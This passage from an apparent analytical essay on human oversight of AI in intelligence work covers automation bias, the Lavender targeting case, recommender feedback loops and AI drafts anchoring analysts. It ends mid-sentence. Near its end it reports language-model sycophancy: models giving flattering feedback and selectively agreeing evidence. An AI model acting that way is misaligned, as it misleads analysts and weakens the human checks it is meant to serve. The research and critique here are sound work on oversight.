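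The last analyst reads everything, takes all the time needed and overrules a correct finding out of prejudice. The program has found launchers of a new design, and the analyst is sure that engineers from that country could not have built them. This analyst does not simply approve whatever the program finds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can serve bad ends. In their example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and both of their conditions hold. The analyst's case is less clear, because the judgement follows prejudice rather than the facts. It also depends on whose reasons count, since the result follows the analyst's reasons but not those of the agency, which has standards against such prejudice. It seems best to say that the analyst had control over the report and used it badly, while the agency had too little control over the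 analyst. Either way, a human override can make a report worse, so frequent overrides would not show that people are improving the analysis.

### Blame without control

Accountability without control can also be unfair to the person held accountable. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed, and found that a person can be blamed despite having had limited control over what the system did. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* contrasts this with the common assurance that a human in the loop can always overrule the machine.

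DiNapoli gives the example of the US destroyer *John S. McCain*, which turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew's mistakes and poor knowledge of their own systems, and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, concluded that the design of the ship's fairly new touch-screen steering system had made such errors more likely. In the mode the crew was using, one station could take over steering from another without the agreement of the sailor there. Control had passed to a different station by accident, and the crew could not work out which one had it. The crew did make mistakes, but according to press reports that DiNapoli cites, nobody who developed or installed the system faced any known consequences.

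An analyst who signs the one-minute warning is in a similar position. If the reported launchers turn out to be lorries, it is much easier to identify the analyst than whoever decided how many drafts one person should clear in a day.

Kozlovski distinguishes three senses of "responsible": being a fair target for blame, being able to explain the decision, and having acted in a way that reflects one's own values. Kozlovski applies them to Herbert, a personnel executive who rejects a job applicant because an accredited hiring program recommended it. The program is biased against Black women, and Herbert has no way of knowing this. He can explain why he relied on the program but not why it recommended rejecting the applicant. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not directly responsible for the discrimination in any of the three senses.

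This excuses Herbert only because he had good grounds to trust the program. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. An analyst who relies on a program knowing that nobody has tested it for the task is closer to the coin-tosser than to Herbert. To decide which of them an analyst resembles, we need to know what the agency told its staff about the program's limits.

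The threat of blame makes people more careful only when they can act on it. An analyst with one minute and no access to the intercepts can only refuse to sign, and few agencies would tolerate that for long. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome, not just someone to blame for it.

### Whether a person should approve every output

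If human approval can be a mere formality, agencies might do better to stop requiring it. The philosopher Davidovic makes roughly this case about weapons in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022). Davidovic shares the aims of those who call for human control but worries that they will end up with a pretence of it.

Some systems work less well with a person in the loop, such as a ship's defenses when they must react faster than a human can. In those cases, safety cannot justify keeping the person there. This argument applies only partly to intelligence analysis, because few assessments are due within seconds. It applies best to narrow tasks such as scoring image tiles, where agencies can compare the program's accuracy with and without a reviewer.

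Davidovic's more troubling argument concerns how developers test a system together with its operators. When operators distrust a correct output, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept it. Davidovic imagines a targeting program whose testers lose confidence whenever something resembling a school bus appears beside a legitimate target. The developers remove the distracting detail, the testers agree with the program more often, and the measured accuracy goes up. Yet the system now makes its judgement easier to accept, and Davidovic doubts that the operators' control is still meaningful.

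The same could easily happen to a summarising tool if developers judged it by how often analysts accepted its drafts. The developers might learn to leave out the stray facts that make analysts hesitate. Such tuning isn't necessarily bad, because a clearer display can also help people spot errors. Much depends on whether developers also test with wrong outputs and check that operators still reject them, which measuring agreement alone would not show.

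Davidovic also sees no moral difference between picking out one target and defining a class of targets if the information is equally good. By extension, a rule such as "report every vehicle of this type at this site" could express an analyst's judgement as well as a hundred separate decisions. But the information has to stay equally good, and a rule written in March doesn't take account of changes at the site in June.

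DiNapoli agrees that the loop is the wrong thing to look for, but wants to replace it with a standard of meaningful control. DiNapoli objects that people can draw a loop wherever they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is defined as driving the car, but only on the loop if it is defined as keeping a safe distance. The idea also includes no test of quality, DiNapoli argues, so a person asleep at the controls counts as much as one who is awake. DiNapoli defines control as generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. People can exercise this control by designing and testing the system, operating it or supervising it, and less involvement at one stage calls for more at another.

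The proposal is for the Pentagon and mainly concerns targeting, but it also covers target development, which is analytic work. In DiNapoli's intelligence example, an analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets and words the request carefully. DiNapoli says the analyst's control is an illusion if the platform's developers don't understand how it produces such lists.

There is a good case that people can control a system through its design and testing. DiNapoli discusses a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and can run without an operator. It applies judgements that engineers made in advance about what counts as a threat. Engineers can also understand a program without following every internal step. Kepler understood the motion of the planets from observation decades before Newton explained it, and extensive testing might give engineers a similar understanding of an opaque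 model. This is harder in intelligence work because the targets try to deceive the agency observing them. A state that learns how an agency finds its launchers will hide them differently, and earlier test results will then be out of date.

Supervision has limits too. DiNapoli compares the supervisor to someone making popcorn in a microwave, who can't control each kernel but can stop the machine when the popcorn starts to burn. This kind of supervision works for a stream of routine detections, where one error matters little, but less well for a single assessment that a president reads before deciding on a strike. To the objection that people can't check everything a machine has processed, DiNapoli replies that a conductor need not play every instrument. But a conductor hears the whole orchestra, while an analyst with only a summary doesn't see the material behind it.

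DiNapoli sees the standard's vagueness as a strength and compares it to the "reasonable person" of negligence law, which courts apply to very different situations. But courts apply that test in public, case by case, whereas an intelligence agency would mostly interpret its standard for itself, in secret.

For intelligence analysis, the most useful part of DiNapoli's proposal may be the trade-off between stages, in which more testing can make up for less review, although DiNapoli doesn't say how much testing is enough. The article illustrates this with a father walking two small children towards a busy road. He trusts his own child to stop when told because he has spent years teaching her, but he may need to take the neighbour's child by the hand. Intelligence agencies now rely heavily on language models that other organisations built and trained. By DiNapoli's rule, the agencies should supervise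 those models more closely than a classifier they trained themselves.

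## Whether analysts catch the machine's mistakes

Being able to reject a machine's output gives an analyst control only if the analyst would reject bad output. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in aviation, medicine and the military. They have found that people sometimes accept output they had good reason to doubt and sometimes reject output they should have used.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

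Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine raised no alert. If the launcher program flags a grain lorry and an analyst reports a launcher, even though the picture shows a lorry, the analyst has made an error of commission. An analyst who misses a launcher under some trees because the program didn't flag it has made an error of omission.

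An analyst shows automation bias by accepting a wrong output after giving too little weight to contrary evidence that they had or could easily have got. The term does not cover an analyst who sees only a summary with an intercept missing.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than human judgement. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

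The same analyst can trust the machine too much at one time and too little at another. They may accept routine detections without checking them on a busy afternoon, then dismiss a correct one that contradicts a long-held view. Telling analysts to be more suspicious may therefore lead them to reject more correct output as well as more wrong output.

### Why people stop checking

Checking a machine's output takes attention, which people use sparingly. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey gave this as the main explanation for over-reliance on machines. People are especially likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot on their minds. Time pressure makes this more likely, as does even a small amount of extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data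 with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

A good record also makes people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If the launcher program is right 98 times in 100, an analyst who checks every detection will nearly always find nothing to correct, so it is reasonable to check less. This becomes a problem when the program is used over forest after two years over desert and the analyst still checks as little as before.

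The way a system presents its output also affects whether analysts catch its mistakes. A classifier's score of 0.62 looks doubtful, whereas a language model may give reasons for a wrong answer. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* warns that these models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses. An analyst then has to find the flaw in an argument, which is harder than noticing a low score.

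Over time, people may lose the skill that checking requires. Fortune (2025) reported on a study in *Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of doctors who had used AI to help find abnormalities during colonoscopies. When they worked without the AI, they found abnormalities at a lower rate than before they started using it. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, was surprised by the result and could only speculate that over-reliance was part of the cause. Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for intelligence analysts, but an analyst who reads summaries for several years gets little practice working through the original intercepts.

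Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite evidence that people distrust a system after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable, and that confident people are more likely to reject its advice. High stakes also seem to increase this aversion.

### Experiments in military settings

Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy's by looking at features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. They gave an initial answer, and in most rounds they then received advice from "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random,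 and participants could keep or change their answer.

People's willingness to change an answer on an AI's advice rose and then fell as their background in AI (knowledge, familiarity and experience) increased. It was 20% among people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and dropped to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

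Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. There is also little data at the expert end of the curve, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions on AI fully correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had been to university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

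The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI.

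Kahn and colleagues found almost the same rate of algorithm aversion in the two groups, 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and concluded that people discount correct advice more readily than they accept wrong advice. These figures probably overstate the problem. The AI was right in about half of the trials, so a rate of 44% would mean that people rejected nearly nine-tenths of its correct advice. But cadets had got 77% of their practice rounds right, so many of them had presumably given the correct answer before they saw the advice, and by keeping it they were agreeing with the AI. The researchers caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

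The task is fairly close to imagery work, where someone compares a shape with a reference guide, but much further from reading a summary of intercepts, so the results may not apply equally to all intelligence analysts. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another, and the same caution seems right for reassuring results.

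Two features of the experiment probably made automation bias look milder than it would be at an analyst's desk. Participants always answered before they saw the advice, which is known to reduce over-reliance, whereas an analyst who receives a machine's draft sees its answer first. The survey also had a median length of twelve minutes, which left little time for boredom or for the trust that builds up over months of correct output. The experiment could not test errors of omission, because participants had no chance to find something the adviser had failed to mention.

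*Black Box Warfare* (July 2026), a study by Israeli researchers Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to real working conditions. They built a replica of a military targeting aid and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026) also summarises the study in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the machine, especially if many civilians might die. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

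This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to machines. A survey experiment described in *Trust but Verify*, from West Point's Modern War Institute, also found that US service members were often sceptical about working alongside AI. But preferring a human source doesn't show that someone can tell a sound machine recommendation from a faulty one. An officer who approved 10% fewer of the machine's targets, sound and faulty alike, would look averse to the machine and still let most of its errors through. The decision was also whether to strike, which people consider more carefully than whether to accept the fortieth routine detection of the day.

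### Evidence on intelligence analysts

The closest thing to a test on analysts is a small study, *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025), of 29 German soldiers on a master's course in intelligence. The soldiers had 50 news articles and half an hour to brief a commander on the 2017 sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, where governments gave conflicting accounts of who was responsible. Fourteen had a tool that answered questions with references, summarised articles and tagged names and places, and the other fifteen had ordinary keyword search.

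The group with AI scored 18.2 points on average, against 11.5 for the group without. Its probability estimates were also closer to those of seven experienced military analysts whose answers served as the standard. The gain came mostly from questions with short factual answers, such as what weapons the United States used when it retaliated. On questions that required an argument from ambiguous evidence, the difference was not statistically significant.

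The experiment used realistic material and shows that AI can help analysts who are short of time, but it did not measure whether they would catch the tool's mistakes. The only hint is that three soldiers who had planned to use the automatic tags to find relevant articles gave up on them after seeing errors, such as people tagged as places. Those errors were much easier to spot than a wrong sentence in an otherwise good summary.

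There is even less evidence on other professionals. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in investigations that use public sources, cites a study of only ten professional threat hunters, who look for intruders in computer networks. They mistook deliberately deceptive content for genuine content. So there is currently very little evidence on whether trained analysts reliably catch a machine's errors.

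### Whether people and machines do better together

Broader research has tested whether a person and an AI system together outperform either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. This puts experiments with different scoring systems on one scale, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

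People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

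The earlier analysis covered mostly older software. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), published in October, covers generative AI and draws 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. It found the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone (0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the two (−0.35). AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small human checks, so some entries may be wrong. Even so, the similarity to the earlier, hand-built analysis makes the overall result more believable.

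For intelligence agencies, this makes human review hardest to justify in the tasks machines do best. If NGA is right that its models match or exceed people at detecting objects, a person who checks each detection could easily lower accuracy. By contrast, an analyst may well know more than the model about another government's intentions, but it can take years to find out who was right, and sometimes nobody ever does. The averages also may not apply to a given intelligence task, because results varied enormously between experiments and few of the experiments resembled intelligence work.

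### The arithmetic of review

Careful reviewers can make a system's output worse. Suppose the launcher program flags 1,000 sites and is wrong about 50 of them. Reviewers check every flag, catching 40% of the errors and wrongly rejecting 3% of the 950 correct flags. They remove 20 errors but add about 29, so the reviewed output contains more mistakes than the original.

The reviewers remove 20 of the errors, which leaves 30, but they also throw out about 29 real launchers. This raises the total number of mistakes from 50 to about 59, even though the reviewers accept 97% of the correct flags. There are 19 times as many correct flags as wrong ones, so rejecting even 3% of the correct flags adds more mistakes than the reviewers remove.

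In general, review reduces the total number of mistakes only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *r* is the share of correct items that they wrongly reject. With *c* at 40% and *r* at 3%, the two sides balance when the machine is wrong about 7% of the time. The same reviewers are a clear help with a poor machine and a hindrance with a very good one:

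| Machine's errors per 1,000 flags | Errors that reviewers catch | Errors left | Correct flags that reviewers reject | Total mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | about 29 | about 59 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | about 30 | about 36 |

The last row is probably too kind to the reviewers, because people tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

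*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes a machine that does better without human correction. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the plane's computer sets its angle. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick because a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible for the aircraft.

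Review can be worthwhile even when it increases the total number of mistakes, because it changes what kind of mistakes remain. In the launcher example, reviewers removed 20 false alarms but added about 29 misses. If each flag could lead to a strike, a false alarm might kill the driver of a grain lorry, while the agency could look for a missed launcher again the next day. The review is worthwhile if a false alarm is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a miss (28.5 divided by 20). If the purpose is to warn a city of an attack, misses may be much worse than false alarms, and the same review would then do more harm than good.

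The agency could also send the 49 or so rejected flags to a second analyst with plenty of time. If that analyst sorted them all correctly, only the 30 uncaught errors would remain, and the agency would need only 49 careful checks instead of 1,000. Developers could also use reviewers' corrections to find what to fix, such as a cluster of errors in forested areas.

The calculation requires all three rates, and agencies publish none of them. It also leaves out launchers that the program never flagged, since no reviewer sees them. The rates are likely to be worst when review happens at the last moment. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, also from the Modern War Institute, calls late human overrides in combat the least trustworthy way to fix a system's errors, because time is short and information is incomplete.

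### Lavender

The most disputed real-world case is Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Its analytic task was to mark people as probable members of an armed group. The military then used its output to help decide whom to kill.

Abraham (2024) made the system widely known in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the sources, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system right about 90% of the time, and then approved its wide use. Some of the people it wrongly marked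 had only a loose connection to an armed group, or none.

If both figures were correct for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it should not have been there. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour per name, the review would have taken about 18 years. Checking that the target was a man would catch hardly any of the errors that mattered, because a male civil servant listed by mistake because of his phone contacts would pass.

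The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Researchers still disagree about how long the reviews took. Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept. *Black Box Warfare*, published two months later, still mentions reports that "suggested" approvals took as little as 20 seconds. Neither the military's records of review times nor an independent count of errors appears to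 be public.

Later criticism has focused more on law and scale. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (September 2026), the German site netzpolitik.org interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that concluded Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel argued in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), also for +972, that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Shereshevsky raises a related worry that applies even if the machine makes no mistakes. A human team might find a hundred lawful targets in a year and a machine fifty in a day, and an army that can attack far more targets may do so even where it would once have held back.

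It is therefore reasonable to treat the 20 seconds and the 10% as serious testimony from insiders, which the military disputes and nobody has settled. The disagreement may matter less for the question of control than it seems, because in both accounts the important decision came from above. If the officers are right, they were following a procedure that their superiors had approved after seeing the error rate. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders had decided how much uncertainty to accept. Greater scepticism of machines among junior officers would have changed little in either case. Kahn and colleagues also place the fault with the organisation when staff are under standing orders to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

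### Whether training, explanations or experience solve the problem

Agencies can reply that they will train their analysts. The West Point results give this some support, and Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that they suggest training against automation bias "could be effective". The evidence is limited, though, because cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point and differ from the public in many ways besides their lessons on AI. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. In the statistical model, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, so the study doesn't show what protected the cadets. The earlier nine-country curve also gives reason for caution about short courses, since people with a modest background in AI were the most ready to change their answers on an AI's advice.

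The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but in the 2026 analysis explanations were correlated with larger gains over people working alone. The explanations may not have caused those gains, because the experiments that included them may differ in other ways. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that audit software, reviews the research on human users and offers a plausible reason for the conflict. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Linking each sentence of a summary to the intercept behind it makes checking easy, while three paragraphs on why the launchers are probably moving give the analyst more to read and more arguments that could persuade them.

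In the Israeli experiment, when participants received more detailed information, they became as willing to approve strikes based on the machine's intelligence as on that of human officers. The researchers describe this as less aversion to the machine and more thoughtful evaluation. The increase in approvals would be an improvement if the machine's recommendations were sound, but harmful if they were faulty.

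Experience helps in one respect: people who are better than the machine at a task tend to overrule it in the right places. But experienced people still need time. The seven experts in the German study, who had no AI and no deadline, took an average of three hours and 49 minutes to do the work that the students had to do in 30 minutes. Experience in a subject also doesn't teach someone how language models fail. The review of open-source investigations describes professionals who had long experience of cyber threats but little familiarity with language models. They said the main obstacles to using the models were made-up content and the difficulty of checking it.

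One measure with better support is to have people reach their own answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. But an analyst who must read forty intercepts before opening the summary saves no time, and the practice conflicts with the CIA's plan for an AI coworker that helps write the key judgments. An agency could still require it for the few judgments that matter most, and have analysts write down what they expect before they see the draft.

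## How automated selection limits what analysts consider

An analyst who reaches an answer before opening the machine's draft still reasons from material that software has selected. A filter removes some reports. A ranking keeps every report but puts most so far down the list that nobody reads them. A summary leaves out much of the detail in each report, and a first draft contains a conclusion that the analyst sees before forming one.

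The power to reject a program's selections does little to remove these limits, because it doesn't cover the reports the program left out. An analyst who rejects a whole list still has the full pile of reports and no more time to read it.

### What a perfect reader still misses

Suppose 10,000 reports have come in about the neighbouring state, and 100 of them are relevant to the question of the launchers. A program selects 200 reports for the analyst, including 80 of the 100. The program is useful because 40% of its selection is relevant, compared with 1% of all the reports. But even an analyst who reads all 200 perfectly never sees the other 20 relevant reports.

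The effect depends on which 20 reports the program misses. If ten of the 100 relevant reports suggest that the launchers are going to a repair depot, not to the border, and the program misses reports at random, the analyst will see about eight of those ten, so the overall picture will change little. The chance of losing all ten is about one in 94 million. Random misses are more dangerous when a hypothesis rests on very few reports. If only three reports mention the depot, the chance of losing them all is about 0.7%, and if only one does, it is 20%.

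Now suppose that all 20 missing reports are in a dialect that the program handles badly and that people speak around the depot. All ten reports about the depot are now missing. The analyst reads 80 relevant reports, none of which mention a depot, and may become more confident because they are consistent. Yet the program has still found 80% of the relevant reports, so its overall score is unchanged.

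Someone could look for the gap, but it would take a lot of work. Only 20 of the 9,800 discarded reports are relevant, so a person reading them in random order would get through about 470 on average before finding the first. Sampling by group would be quicker, but somebody would first have to suspect that the dialect was the problem. If only 300 of the 10,000 reports are in the dialect, a speaker could then read them all and find all 20.

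The losses also accumulate when one program feeds another. If a second program summarises the 200 reports and its summary covers three-quarters of the relevant ones, the analyst learns about only 60 of the original 100. A third program that drafts key judgments from the summary starts from those 60.

### How clicks can steer collection

Many ranking programs also change as people use them. Stray (2023), in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, considered how this could affect intelligence analysis. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a US research centre that helped fund the work, had challenged researchers to automate a "tailored daily report", similar to the President's Daily Brief but with a separate version for each intelligence worker. The software would have to choose reports without anyone searching for them, which computer scientists call recommendation.

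No formula captures what "relevant" means, so recommenders usually rely on what people do, such as what they click on and how long they spend reading it. Stray describes how this can produce a feedback loop:

1. The program shows an analyst a ranked list of reports.
2. The analyst tends to click on reports near the top, even when later ones are just as relevant.
3. The program treats the clicks as a sign of relevance and ranks similar reports higher, both for this analyst and for colleagues.
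4. The analysts read more about the favoured topic and come to see it as more important.
5. They ask for more collection on that topic.
6. The new reports enter the pool, which gives the program more of the same to recommend.

If the first week's lists happened to put the northern border first, the agency could end up with many reports on the north and very few on the south. A reader might then mistake the difference in volume for a difference in the neighbouring army's activity.

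Stray compares this to Paul Pillar's account of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Pillar wrote that the intelligence agencies face "a field of rocks" and can't turn over every one. When policymakers kept urging them to look under certain rocks, the resulting volume of reporting made whatever lay there seem a bigger part of the problem than it was. Political pressure caused the distortion in Pillar's account, but Stray argues that anything that biases the choice of what to examine could have the same effect.

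Programs that don't learn can also produce such distortions. Lindsay (2017) studied the information systems of a US special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar Province, where staff freely copied and modified digital files to organise their work. Lindsay concluded that the systems amplified the preferences of the Naval Special Warfare community instead of clarifying what was happening in the province. The task force was also unable or unwilling to assess its own effectiveness, so there was little to correct the distortion.

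The evidence for Stray's argument is much stronger for some steps than for others:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Clicks can amplify a ranking that began by chance | Measured in experiments with music recommendations |
| Recommenders gradually narrow what people read or watch | Simulated, typically on the assumption that people come to prefer what they have already seen |
| Recommenders change what people believe | Unclear: digital media use correlates with polarisation, but paying people to quit social media reduced polarisation in some studies and increased it in others |
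| The same loop would affect intelligence analysts | Argued from the other cases |
| Biased analysis would lead to biased collection | Argued, with Iraq as an analogy |

The danger to intelligence is therefore plausible but unmeasured. It still deserves attention because CSIS proposed in 2020 that agencies build a very similar system. Its recommender would learn from analysts' past searches and could pool what it learned across teams and agencies.

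Stray's general remedy is to give the program human feedback other than clicks. One option is to let analysts adjust the recommendations, for example by asking for more varied sources or for evidence against their current view. But few people use such controls, and analysts caught in a feedback loop may not realise they need to. Programs can also diversify their recommendations automatically, but they usually do this by choosing texts that differ from each other, and these texts may still all support one hypothesis.

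Stray has more hope for regular grading by people. The intelligence community already has a rating scale for judging whether a report meets the analytic standards in Directive 203, and graders could apply a similar scale to samples of a recommender's output. Because skilled grading is expensive, developers could also train a model to predict the grades and use its predictions in the ranking. YouTube and Facebook already do this with user surveys, so the technique works at scale, but its use in intelligence is only a proposal. Stray leaves open who would do the grading. He says grading could make a system as unbiased as a careful human analyst, but not more so.

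In the launcher example, graders who see only the 200 selected reports would probably give the program the same marks whether it missed reports at random or missed every report in one dialect. To tell the difference, they would also need to read a sample of the discarded reports.

### When the software drafts first

Generative AI can affect an analysis even earlier if, as Pfaff argues, it helps frame the problem. An analyst who asks a language model for possible explanations of the launchers' movements and gets four can reject them all, but would then have to think of a fifth with four well-written ones already in mind.

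Pfaff points out that human colleagues influence each other in much the same way, but a model can influence many analysts at once, and do so repeatedly at every stage. Pfaff worries that this will push analysts toward the most common interpretation, although their professional standards encourage dissent. Analysts would mainly judge the machine's interpretations instead of developing their own.

Pfaff offers no measurements, but recent experiments on writing support part of the argument. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied people writing about whether social media is good for society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, an AI assistant suggested a continuation. The researchers had set the assistant to favour one side. They analysed 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 further participants while showing them replays of their own sessions.

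Writers often began judging the assistant's suggestions before they had finished thinking of their own ideas, and then built on those suggestions. Topics the assistant suggested were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers didn't notice this influence and felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. Officials give a similar assurance about analysts.

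The effect may be weaker with ordinary tools, because this assistant was designed to be one-sided. Its suggestions continued what people had already typed, so some writers might have written about those topics anyway.

People also change finished drafts very little. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers gave their views on propositions, and a language model then wrote a paragraph for them to edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and most edits were tiny. Writers edited fewer than 30% even when the model had received only a number from 0 to 100 for how strongly they agreed and had to supply all the reasons itself, so the quality of the drafts may not fully explain why they changed so little.

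This pattern is consistent with anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees shifts their own answer toward it. An analyst who receives a draft that calls an attack "likely" may change it to "fairly likely" without asking whether they would have reached a similar judgment on their own. Expertise may give some protection. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people revising scientific abstracts made smaller edits on average when AI had written the text, but those with doctorates made larger edits to the AI-written text. However, rewording an abstract is a different task from noticing that it left out a hypothesis.

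How a tool presents its help also matters. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared a chat window with software comments attached to particular passages of the writer's own text. With the attached comments, writers pasted in fewer words, changed less of the document and felt more in control, and their revisions were about equally good. Feeling in control proves little by itself, since the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study felt that way too. But with attached comments, a person writes the first draft.

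Time pressure makes it harder to start from scratch. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. An analyst who spends the day establishing that the evidence is too thin looks less productive than one who posts a clear answer by noon. Nobody has to intend this effect, and it rarely causes an immediate error, so an agency could go a long time without noticing it. Edmondson wants analysts to make an explicit "posture choice", which presumably means deciding openly whether a question needs a quick answer or a slow one, instead of letting the platform set the pace.

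Pfaff makes five recommendations:

- Analysts should mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts they used.
- Agencies should require dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques for considering alternatives.
- They should use several AI models together with human judgement, so that analysts don't all converge on the same answer.
- They should train analysts in the models' weaknesses, including made-up content and overconfidence.
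- They should keep audit logs, and review cases where judgments derived from AI led to mistakes.

Describing the prompts seems especially useful here, because a reviewer could then see that an analyst had asked only about an attack. An audit log would help with omissions only if it also recorded what the program had left out or ranked low.

### Software that agrees with its user

Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that AI assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when users said they liked it, and more negative feedback when users said they disliked it. An analyst may therefore get more positive feedback from a model on a draft by mentioning that they wrote it.

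Agreement can also affect which evidence a model offers, even if everything it offers is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show why this would mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a person names a hypothesis and the model responds with examples that fit it. If the person treats these examples as a fair sample of the world, then on average

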